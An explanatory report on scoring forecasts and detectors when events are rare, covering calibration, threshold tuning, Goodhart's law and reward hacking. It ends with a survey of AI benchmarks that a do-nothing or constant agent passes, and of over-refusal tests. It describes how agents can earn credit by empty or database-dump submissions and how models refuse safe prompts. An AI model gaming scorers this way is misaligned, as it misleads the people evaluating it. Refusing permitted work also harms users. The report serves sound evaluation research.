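AUROC and AP use only the order of the scores, so they don't measure whether events forecast at 20% happen 20% of the time. Baygin and colleagues made three versions of one set of forecasts, one accurate, one too cautious and one too confident. All three had an AUROC of 0.825.

Two common measures do check the probabilities. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Log loss is the average, over all cases, of −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. Lower is better for both. The accurate version had a Brier score of 0.157, the cautious one 0.170, and the overconfident one 0.168.

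A forecaster who always says zero has an error of 1 whenever the event happens and 0 otherwise, for a Brier score of π. At 1% prevalence that is 0.01, which looks nearly perfect on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For any constant forecast c, the Brier score is:

π(1 − c)² + (1 − π)c² = π(1 − π) + (c − π)²

The best constant is therefore the base rate π, which scores 0.0099. Log loss penalizes "always zero" much more severely, because −ln 0 is infinite and a single event makes the average infinite. But a constant forecast of 1% has a log loss of just 0.056, which also looks excellent to anyone who doesn't know the prevalence.

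### Proper scoring rules and skill

Both measures are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q.

Under a proper score such as the Brier score, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, but they may know nothing about individual cases. If the base rate π is 1%, a forecaster who knows only that rate should forecast 1% every time. The expected Brier score is then π(1 − π), or 0.0099, which is close to the perfect score of 0 because the event is rare. Forecasting zero every time worsens the expected score by only π², or 0.0001.

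The skill formula given earlier removes this advantage when the baseline is someone who always forecasts the base rate:

Brier skill = 1 − Brier score / [π(1 − π)]

"Always zero" gets −π / (1 − π), which is slightly negative. For comparison, suppose the screening model forecasts 13.9% for the cases it flags and 0.2% for the rest, matching the share of positives in each group.

| Forecast at 1% prevalence | Brier score | Log loss | Brier skill |
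|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.0100 | infinite | −0.010 |
| Always 0.1% | 0.0100 | 0.070 | −0.008 |
| Always 1% (the base rate) | 0.0099 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0.2500 | 0.693 | −24.3 |
| Screening model | 0.0089 | 0.038 | 0.103 |

The raw Brier scores of the model and "always zero" differ by about 0.001, but their skill scores differ clearly. The model's skill score is 0.103, which is also its value on Doolittle's 1885 measure. The same calculation with log loss gives a skill score of 0.33, so a report has to state which scoring rule it used.

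The baseline also needs to be chosen carefully. Suppose every event falls in one tenth of the year, when the rate is 10%. A forecaster who says 10% in that season and zero for the rest of the year has a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 and a skill of 0.091. That is almost as high as the screening model's skill, even though the forecaster uses only the date. A seasonal base rate would be a fairer baseline.

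### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, reporters sought out the few economists who had predicted it.

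This practice rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. Suppose disaster strikes on 10 of 1,000 days. A careful forecaster gives a 20% chance of disaster on 40 of those days, and disaster strikes on 8 of them. On the other 960 days, the forecaster gives a 0.2% chance, and disaster strikes on 2.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all 1,000 days | Brier score, the 10 disaster days |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.0084 | 0.71 |
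| Always 1% | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| Always 0 | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| Always 90% | 0.8020 | 0.01 |

The careful forecaster scores best and the alarmist by far the worst across all days, but the alarmist looks almost perfect when only disaster days are counted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the incentive to exaggerate: it brings great credit if the event occurs and no penalty if it doesn't, because nobody checks forecasts of events that didn't happen.

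Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. They compared an ideal forecaster, who knew everything that could be known in advance, with an "extremist" who added a large constant to the ideal forecasts. The extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12. The reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the ideal forecaster then gets the extreme cases right too.

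The Brier score stops being proper when an evaluator selects or weights cases by their outcome. If disaster days count w times as much as other days, a forecaster who believes the probability of disaster is q does best by reporting wq / (wq + 1 − q). When w is 99, which gives the two classes equal total weight at 1% prevalence, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% should report 50%. If only disaster days count, the best report is 100% whatever the forecaster believes.

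Recall has the same weakness when reported alone, since it too looks only at cases where the event happened.

Evaluators can safely select cases by the forecast instead, for example by checking how often disaster followed a forecast of 20%. For forecasts of amounts, such as rainfall, they can also use a proper score that emphasizes extremes. In one version, the evaluator treats "above 50 mm", "above 60 mm" and so on as separate yes-or-no events, calculates a Brier score for each, and gives the higher amounts more weight. The evaluator fixes the weights in advance and scores every day, including dry ones. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, a score of this kind ranked the ideal forecaster first again, with 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. However, a forecaster who ignored all current information and always gave the long-run distribution scored 0.019, so even a proper score can barely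 separate the best possible forecast from a constant one.

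## What a system tuned to the metric learns to do

Developers use metrics to build detectors as well as to judge them. They adjust a decision threshold, or choose among trained models, until the score stops rising. When the class is rare, this can produce a detector that always gives the same answer, and which answer it gives depends on the metric.

### Tuning for accuracy

Suppose a system gives each case a probability p of being positive, and its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 20% of the cases it puts at 20% are positive. Flagging a case is correct with probability p, and leaving it unflagged is correct with probability 1 − p. The rule with the best expected accuracy therefore flags a case only if p is at least one half.

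When positives are rare, few cases reach a 50% probability of being positive. The odds that a case is positive are π / (1 − π) times the likelihood ratio of the evidence. At a prevalence of 1%, π / (1 − π) is 1/99, so the evidence must be at least 99 times as likely in a positive case as in a negative one. A flag from the screening model has a likelihood ratio of only 16, which gives a probability of 13.9%. If that flag is the only evidence available, the most accurate policy is to call every case negative.

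Detectors that produce a finer score have the same problem. In the table below, the scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for negatives and on a higher value for positives. The table uses 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and the threshold that gives the best accuracy.

| Centre for positives | AUROC | Positives found | False alarms | Total errors |
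|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 49 | 12 | 63 |
| "Always negative" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The detector in the top row ranks a positive above a negative about three times in four, so it has learned a good deal. But when it is tuned for accuracy, it gives the same answer every time, just as a system that has learned nothing would. A constant answer therefore doesn't prove that training failed, and an evaluator who finds one should check the underlying scores.

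The same arithmetic applies to an AI judge trained to match human verdicts, with one point for each match. If humans accept 95% of the answers, a judge that accepts everything scores an average of 0.95 points per answer. Rejecting an answer raises the judge's expected score only when the chance that humans rejected it is above one half.

### How little the best classifier gains

In *Severe Class Imbalance*, Drummond and Holte (2005) report that learning algorithms often do little more than predict the most common class. They argue that better algorithms won't solve this, because even the best possible classifier may barely improve on always predicting that class.

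One measure of success is the share of the majority rule's errors that a classifier removes, where the majority rule always predicts the most common class. If the rule is wrong in 1% of cases and a classifier in 0.4%, the classifier has removed 60% of the errors. By this measure, it does as well as a classifier with a 20% error rate on balanced classes, where the majority rule is wrong half the time.

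By this measure, performance falls quickly as positives get rarer. Drummond and Holte took two classes with bell-curve scores and worked out the best possible classifier at each class ratio. One that removed 80% of the errors on balanced classes removed 50% when negatives outnumbered positives 10 to 1, and 25% at about 50 to 1. At 99 to 1, the same calculation gives about 20%. Classifiers that removed 50% or 20% of the errors on balanced classes were almost indistinguishable from the majority rule by about 20 to 1.

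One of their examples shows why. A single feature takes the values A, B or C, and there are 200 cases in each class:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| Negatives | 20 | 60 | 120 |

Value A is the strongest evidence for a positive, with a likelihood ratio of 6. Once negatives outnumber positives by more than 6 to 1, even most cases with value A are negative, so the most accurate rule never flags anything. If instead 100 of the positives had value A and no negatives did, a classifier could flag those cases without a false alarm and remove half of the majority rule's errors, however rare positives became.

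A classifier therefore keeps its advantage only if there are many positives that almost no negatives resemble. Drummond and Holte fitted decision trees to ten standard datasets. Regions containing only one class covered nearly all of the data in just one of the ten, a chess dataset.

Practical algorithms do worse than the theoretical best. The nearest-neighbour method gives each case the label of the most similar training case. In the easiest of Drummond and Holte's simulations, it removed 80% of the errors on balanced classes but only 10% when the class ratio was 50 to 1. Beyond 100 to 1, it made more errors than the majority rule.

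These results depend on how much harm each kind of error does. When the harms are unequal, the best rule flags a case if p times the harm of a miss is at least (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. The screening model has 80 hits and 495 false alarms, so it beats the always-negative rule once a miss does more than 6.2 times the harm of a false alarm. Drummond and Holte accept that unequal harms can offset rarity, but point out that fully offsetting an imbalance of 100 to 1 takes a harm ratio of similar size.

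They also suggest changing what counts as a case. One of them had worked on predicting wheel failures on trains. A railway could predict failures for each axle or each eight-wheel car rather than each wheel. Positives would then be a larger share of the cases, which is the opposite of the effect of cutting Finley's districts in half, and the warning might be almost as useful.

### Tuning for F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that when a system's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 the system can achieve.

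A short version of the argument works for large samples. The bottom of the F1 formula, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of flagged cases plus the number of positives, so:

F1 = 2TP / (flagged cases + positives)

Flagging one more case with probability p adds 2p, on average, to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, just as a new mark raises a student's average only if it is above that average. A developer who starts with the most probable case and works down should stop when p falls to half the F1 reached so far. F1 can't exceed 1, so this threshold can't exceed 0.5.

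The screening model has an F1 of 0.237, so the threshold that maximizes F1 is half that, or about 11.9%. The cases it flags have a 13.9% probability of being positive, and the others have a 0.2% probability. Tuning for F1 therefore keeps the flags, while tuning for accuracy removes them all because their probability is below 50%.

Suppose a system knows only the prevalence, so it gives every case the probability π. It can then do no better than flag cases at random, and random flagging, as shown earlier, has its highest expected F1 when it flags every case. The threshold rule gives the same result. Flagging everything scores 2π / (1 + π), and half of that, π / (1 + π), is slightly less than π, so every case is just above the threshold.

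Accuracy and F1 thus push an ignorant system to opposite constants:

| Metric | Flag a case if p is at least | Best policy if p is 1% for every case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | Flag nothing |
| F1 | Half the best F1 | Flag everything |
| Balanced accuracy | π | Any policy scores the same |

Some informative systems end up giving the same constant answer. One is the detector with an F1 of 0.632 on balanced data. Of the cases it leaves unflagged, 36% are positive. Because that share exceeds half the detector's F1 (0.316), a developer can raise the F1 to 0.667 by flagging those cases too. The detector then flags every case and no longer shows which ones are riskier.

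The F1 threshold also depends on the other cases in the batch, which would be hard to explain to a patient. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 0.1 probability of being positive. If every other case is less likely to be positive, tuning for F1 means flagging it. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same case goes unflagged.

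A threshold also implies how many false alarms count as much as one miss. If the best F1 is F, the threshold is F/2 and the number is (2 − F) / F. This ratio is 7.4 for the screening model and about 100 for a system that cannot tell the classes apart at 1% prevalence, and it approaches 1 as a system becomes perfect. The weight on a miss therefore depends on how good the system is, not on how much harm a miss does.

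Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, prove that the classifier with the best F1 also has the lowest total cost for a particular pair of error costs. Those costs depend on the best F1, which isn't known in advance, so they propose training several classifiers with different costs and keeping the one with the highest F1. Adjusting only the threshold of a classifier trained with equal costs can do worse, because its scores may not be accurate enough near the new threshold.

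### The platypus label

Lipton and colleagues found an example of the always-positive tendency when they assigned subject labels to biomedical papers. Each paper could have any number of the 26,853 labels in MeSH, a standard medical vocabulary. Their model estimated a probability for every label from the words in the title and abstract. They chose a separate threshold for each label to maximize macro F1.

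The resulting system applied several very rare labels to more than a third of the test papers:

| Label | Papers given the label | Best F1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,346 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| Phosphinic Acids | 1,401 | 0.00015 | 0.00008 |
| Penicillanic Acid | 1,064 | 0.00085 | 0.00043 |
| Adult | 1,063 | 0.700 | 0.350 |
| Platypus | 980 | 0.00047 | 0.00023 |

The model had almost no useful evidence for predicting the label "Platypus." The researchers had compressed the word data to speed up training, and they note that this can remove the rare words that identify a rare label. The best achievable F1 for "Platypus" was therefore tiny. The threshold is half that F1, so it was tiny too, and hundreds of papers scored above it.

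Thresholds chosen for micro F1 produced no such oddities. Micro F1 pools the counts from all labels, so every label has the same threshold, half of the pooled F1. If the pooled F1 were 0.6, a label would need a probability of 0.3, and the system would never apply "Platypus". An uninformative model therefore tends to apply a rare label to everything when tuned for macro F1 and to nothing when tuned for micro F1.

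A high macro F1 can hide this behaviour. No one would deploy a single detector with an F1 of 0.0005, but as one label among thousands it hardly affects the average. Macro F1 also gives developers more to gain from improving rare labels than common ones. Suppose a system has two labels, with prevalences of 50% and 10%, and applies both to everything. Its macro F1 is 0.42. Perfecting the rare label would raise that to 0.83, compared with 0.59 for perfecting the common one.

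Small samples can reverse the tendency to flag everything. Suppose a system gives random scores to 1,000 cases, of which 10 are positive. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.020. But if the top-scoring case is positive, flagging that case alone gives 2/11, or 0.18, and a developer who picks the best threshold on these data will flag almost nothing. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the chosen threshold scored well by luck and will do worse on new data. In their simulations, which used a million random scores per run, the chosen threshold shifted from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing as positives became rarer, although flagging everything had the best expected F1 throughout.

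### Why thresholds move as positives get rarer

Nikolopoulos simulated a moderately good model whose scores stayed the same as prevalence fell from 1% to one in a million. The best threshold for F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.99, and the results for MCC were almost identical. He concludes that both metrics lead to unstable alarm policies when events are very rare.

Judging by his AUROC results, something besides prevalence may have changed in that simulation. His test on real data is cleaner. He trained one model to predict which borrowers would default, then removed defaulters from the test set to lower the prevalence from 6.6% to 0.1%. The threshold that maximized F1 ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, rising as defaults got rarer. At 0.1% only 42 defaulters were left, so the threshold also varied widely between resamplings of the data.

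A threshold of 0.71 doesn't contradict the proof that the best F1 threshold can't exceed 0.5, because the proof assumes calibrated probabilities and Nikolopoulos kept the old scores after removing most of the defaulters. If a score of 0.71 meant a 71% chance of default at the original prevalence, it means only about a 3% chance when 0.1% of borrowers default.

The "excellent" classifier that Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated, with scores centred on 3 for positives and 0 for negatives, shows both effects. The best thresholds for each metric are:

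| Prevalence | Score threshold, accuracy | Positives found | Score threshold, F1 | Same threshold as a probability | Positives found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.03 | 49% | 2.78 | 0.32 | 59% |
| 0.1% | 3.80 | 21% | 3.35 | 0.21 | 36% |
| 0.01% | 4.57 | 6% | 3.88 | 0.11 | 19% |

As positives get rarer, the score threshold that maximizes F1 rises, but the probability that a case at that threshold is positive falls. The detector finds fewer positives whether it is tuned for F1 or for accuracy, but tuning for accuracy brings it close to labeling everything negative much sooner.

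Nikolopoulos also gives a flawed proof that tuning for F1 pushes the threshold to 1 as prevalence approaches zero. His formula for F1 leaves out missed positives, so it is highest when precision is highest, even if the system flags almost nothing. Tuning for this formula pushes the threshold up at any prevalence, so the proof doesn't establish the collapse, although his data do show the drift.

Drift is not always a fault. If the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm are fixed, the score threshold should also rise when positives become rarer, because the same score then means a lower probability. Nikolopoulos recognizes this, but argues that in fields such as bank supervision a miss becomes more harmful as the event gets rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/π. If so, a stable threshold is right, but each institution would have to check whether the harm from a miss does grow this way.

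### Hedging

A forecaster can also raise a score by predicting something other than what he or she believes, which meteorologists call hedging. Hogan and colleagues trace this definition to discussions in the 1950s and distinguish it from a later one, predicting an event more or less often than it occurs. A forecaster who expects more storms than occur, and cuts warnings to match the long-run rate, is hedging in the older sense but not in the later one.

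The older definition is hard to apply to yes-or-no forecasts. Jolliffe pointed out in 2008 that people's beliefs are nearly always probabilities, so a "yes" or "no" differs from what the forecaster believes. Murphy and Daan had proposed a weaker requirement, called consistency, in 1985. A forecaster receives an instruction for turning beliefs into answers, such as "say yes if the probability is above 50%". A score is consistent with that instruction if following it gives the best expected score.

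Accuracy is consistent with the 50% instruction. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, so a forecaster who knew that figure and had the 50% instruction would say "no tornado" all 100 times, as in Gilbert's example. That answer would be honest even though the instruction was badly chosen. If the forecaster were instead told to warn of any tornado risk above 10%, they would have to ignore that instruction to get the best accuracy.

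F1 isn't consistent with any fixed instruction, because its threshold depends on the other cases in the batch. Hogan and colleagues describe a worse possibility for scores that rate some constant or random forecasts above others. A forecaster with real skill may score better by abandoning weather science and guessing at random, at whatever rate gives the best score. An equitable score prevents unskilled forecasters from gaining this way, but a skilled forecaster may still be able to hedge.

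### Goodhart's law

People often explain such failures with Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen.

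At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an account reposted online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and says he never expected people to use it seriously. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a comment on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Strathern put it more simply: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples is the upper second-class degree. The more universities expect students to get one, the less it distinguishes between students.

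Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. A proxy is a measure that stands in for the goal. They describe four variants, shown here with examples from rare-class evaluation:

| Variant | How the relationship breaks | Example with a rare class |
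|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for luck | The best of many thresholds on a small sample does worse on new data |
| Extremal | Selection reaches extremes where the usual relationship no longer holds | Tuning for accuracy removes alarms until none are left |
| Causal | The person in charge changes the measure without changing the goal | An evaluator raises accuracy by adding thousands of easy negatives |
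| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A supplier whose pay depends on accuracy delivers a system that never flags |

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant doesn't resemble Goodhart's original law, and that the adversarial one is too broad to be very useful. The first objection seems fair, since any winner helped by luck tends to do worse later, even if nobody is trying to control anything.

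### Is the constant answer an example?

By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the constant classifier is an example of Goodhart's law only if accuracy was correlated with detecting the rare class and optimizing accuracy then broke that correlation.

Accuracy rises with detection among systems that raise the same number of alarms. Suppose several detectors each flag 575 of the 10,000 screening cases. Each extra hit replaces a false alarm and so adds two correct answers, which raises accuracy from 0.9325 with no hits to 0.9525 with all 100. Ranking these detectors by accuracy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by hits. Finley's results also showed some relationship. In his two most accurate sets of forecasts, 44% and 80% of tornado forecasts came true, compared with 14% in the other two sets.

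The relationship no longer holds when developers can change the number of alarms. If fewer than half of the alarms are correct, removing them all raises accuracy, and the always-negative rule scores 0.99 with no hits. This fits the extremal variant best, because optimization leads to a kind of system that the original comparison didn't include.

Finley is a poor example of Goodhart's law because he didn't tune his forecasts to his percentage, and Gilbert's constant forecaster was imaginary. The simpler explanation is that accuracy was never a valid measure of skill at forecasting tornadoes. Steele (1999) supports this distinction in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explaining that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions of the time, and that spurious ones are a separate problem.

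This objection is right about Finley but much weaker for a modern detector. The constant answer can score high without detecting anything, whether or not anyone tries to exploit that. When a developer tunes a threshold, or a company picks the highest-scoring of a hundred models, the search can find the constant answer without anyone intending it. One routine adjustment is enough to make the bell-curve detector, with its AUROC of 0.76, give the constant answer. Invalidity and Goodhart's law therefore describe different stages of the same failure.

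### When a proxy can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when a proxy is safe to optimize. In the paper, a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions to earn rewards. A proxy and the true reward are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

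In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders, so this proxy is unhackable.

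The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans only the attic, on a random half of days. It earns an average of 0.5 from both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day earns 0 from the proxy but 1 from the true reward, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the available policies include a region where every small change is also allowed, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help. If there are only finitely many policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the main theorem another way and corrects the result for finitely many policies, which fails when the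 policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on a single line. Rules that flag a random share of cases form such a line. For a rare class, flagging a larger share lowers accuracy and raises recall, so the two metrics rank those rules in opposite orders.

The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that add up from one action to the next. A classifier fits if each distinguishable kind of case is treated as a situation, and flagging or not flagging as the action. Accuracy and the total harm from errors both add up in this way. Suppose a miss actually does as much harm as 20 false alarms. The screening model's 80 fewer misses then outweigh its 495 extra false alarms by the equivalent of 80 × 20 − 495 = 1,105 false alarms, but the always-negative rule still has higher accuracy.

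Such disagreements have a simple geometric cause. On a graph of TPR against the false positive rate, systems with equal accuracy lie on a straight line, and so do systems with equal total cost. Unless the two lines through a given system have the same slope, moving the system into the wedge between them improves it on one measure and worsens it on the other.

F1 is a ratio rather than a sum over cases, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the geometric argument still applies. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues show that systems with equal F1 also lie on a straight line, although the line's slope depends on the F1 value. On balanced data, the detector with an F1 of 0.632 ranks above the always-positive rule by accuracy but below it by F1.

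Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse. For rare classes, the threshold calculations do show which way tuning moves. Skalse and colleagues conclude that people can prevent hacking by limiting either the optimization or the set of policies. Fixing the number of alarms limits the set of policies. If every detector must flag exactly 575 of the screening cases, accuracy and total cost rank the detectors in the same order, and no detector can give the same answer for every case.

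## Tests of AI systems that a constant system passes

Many tests of AI systems give the system tasks, such as changing a flight booking or summarizing a chapter, and report the share it completes correctly. These tests have no confusion matrix, but Gilbert's check still applies. On several of them, a system that did the same thing every time would have scored well, and on one it would have beaten an agent built on GPT-4o.

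### Tasks where doing nothing is correct

τ-bench tests AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to carry out a task. The agent plays a customer-service representative. It talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and can change records in a database. Afterwards a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have left. On some tasks it also checks that the agent's messages contain a required piece of text.

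Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, three points lower. In their example, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. An agent that does nothing also passes, because a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged and this task doesn't require the reply to contain any particular text.

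The do-nothing agent follows the always-negative rule, if the positive class is "this task needs a change or a particular piece of text". Suppose a share s of the tasks need neither. Any agent's score is then:

score = s × (pass rate on those tasks) + (1 − s) × (pass rate on the rest)

This has the same form as the accuracy formula. The do-nothing agent passes every task in the first group and none in the second, so its score is s. Its score is six times as high on airline tasks as on retail tasks only because the airline set contains more requests that the agent should refuse.

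The tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing still test something useful. The GPT-4o agent scored below the 38% that doing nothing earns, so it must have failed some of these tasks, probably by making a change it should have refused. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that each additional wrong step that changes the database cuts the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. An agent that never acts avoids all such errors. But if the designers dropped every task that calls for a refusal, the benchmark would not detect an agent that grants every request.

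τ-bench also reports how often an agent passes the same task on all of k attempts, which makes the constant agent look even better. An agent with a 50% chance of passing a task passes it four times in a row only 6% of the time. The do-nothing agent scores 38% for any k.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that prints the entire database and leaves the records unchanged. On a few tasks the required text is a verbatim database entry, so the agent's output contains it. The agent scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

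In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (September 2026) found that an agent passes 5 of 115 τ-bench retail tasks, or about 4%, by doing nothing. They otherwise found the scorer sound. When they corrupted the database change or the answer in a successful run, the score fell from 1 to 0.

### Empty submissions that earn credit

An empty submission can also score well when it is plainly wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in WildClawBench, a test of long real-world jobs, that requires the agent to summarize a book chapter. The agent read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the empty submission invalid, but the scoring program still gave it full marks. The researchers found no sign that the agent was trying to exploit the scorer.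 They recommend scoring only valid submissions, which lowered the score here from 1 to 0.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found a more general fault in ComtradeBench, their own benchmark. An agent has to collect trade records from a simulated data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. The original scorer checked the form of the submission and the agent's report about it, but never compared the records with the true ones. The researchers gave it three submissions with equally tidy reports:

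| Submission | Original score | F1 against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 0.648 | 0 |
| 2,345 invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| The 2,345 true records | 0.987 | 1 |

A reader might take a score of 0.65 to mean that an agent had done about two-thirds of the work. Scoring the records by F1 instead removes the credit for submitting nothing.

WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, has a similar flaw. The correct answer to some of its tasks is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading those tasks accepts an empty reply.

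### What benchmark designers have changed

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark designers. The checklist includes making the correct end state hard to reach by accident and publishing the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. None of the ten benchmarks Zhu's group assessed met every item on reporting.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, built a task generator for the next version, τ²-bench. Completing any task from the generator measurably changes the environment, so an agent that does nothing should fail. A third version followed in March 2026, according to Barres, one of the developers, and Sierra says it includes many community fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. HAL lists wrong answer keys and faulty task descriptions as its reasons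 for dropping the others, so a do-nothing agent may still pass some of the remaining tasks.

These repairs have not removed the problem. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026) reports that an agent that does nothing still earns full marks on 23 of the 146 airline and banking tasks examined in τ²-bench, all of them airline tasks. The scorer can check whether the agent made certain calls, such as looking up a booking, but that check doesn't count towards the score on these tasks.

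A constant agent that does nothing failed all 138 certified tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must repair a fault in real software. It also failed all 72 tasks tested from two command-line benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and TB-Science. On such tasks the untouched files don't pass the tests, so the constant agent scores zero.

A task that a do-nothing agent fails can still be too easy to pass. On another 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, the scorer rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one attempt that missed a step or got a detail slightly wrong. On an average task in this group, it rejected only 53% of such attempts.

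Scorers can also be too strict. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an audit based partly on Zhu and colleagues' checklist to repair 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In more than half of these, the tests did not match the instructions, for example because a test enforced a rule the instructions never mentioned. The designers had reviewed the tasks and tested them for exploits before release, which suggests that a trivial agent should be rerun whenever a benchmark changes.

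### Tests that count only one kind of error

A model that refuses every request never gives harmful help, so it gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Such a test has the same flaw as reporting recall alone. To correct it, researchers add harmless requests and report how many of those the model refuses.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One safe prompt asks how to "kill" a computer process. A model that refuses everything, or refuses whenever a prompt contains an alarming word, will therefore fail. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%, which a test of unsafe prompts alone would not have shown.

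The two refusal rates need to stay separate. If an evaluator pooled the 450 prompts, always refusing would be right 44% of the time and always complying 56%, and both figures would change with the number of prompts of each kind. Multiplying the two success rates, as g-mean² does, gives both constant policies a score of zero.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *OR-Bench*, with 80,000 harmless prompts that models might refuse. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. A model may therefore rank high on safety largely because it refuses more prompts of both kinds, just as a detector can raise its recall by lowering its threshold.

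Tests of truthfulness have the same weakness. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always says "I have no comment" is truthful on every question. So they also judge whether each answer is informative, and report how many answers are both.

| | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
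|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |
| Best model, a version of GPT-3 | 58% | 21% |
| Always "I have no comment" | 100% | 0% |

On truthfulness alone, the constant answer scores higher than the human. The combined figure penalizes constant answers because it counts only answers that are both truthful and informative. If the researchers had averaged the two rates instead, "I have no comment" would have scored 50%. GPT-3 also scores lower on the combined figure than on truthfulness, because 37% of its answers, nearly two-thirds of its truthful ones, were truthful but uninformative.

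### Scoring that rewards guessing

Other tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so the best policy is to answer every question, however small p is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

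They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and charging t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for guessing is then:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

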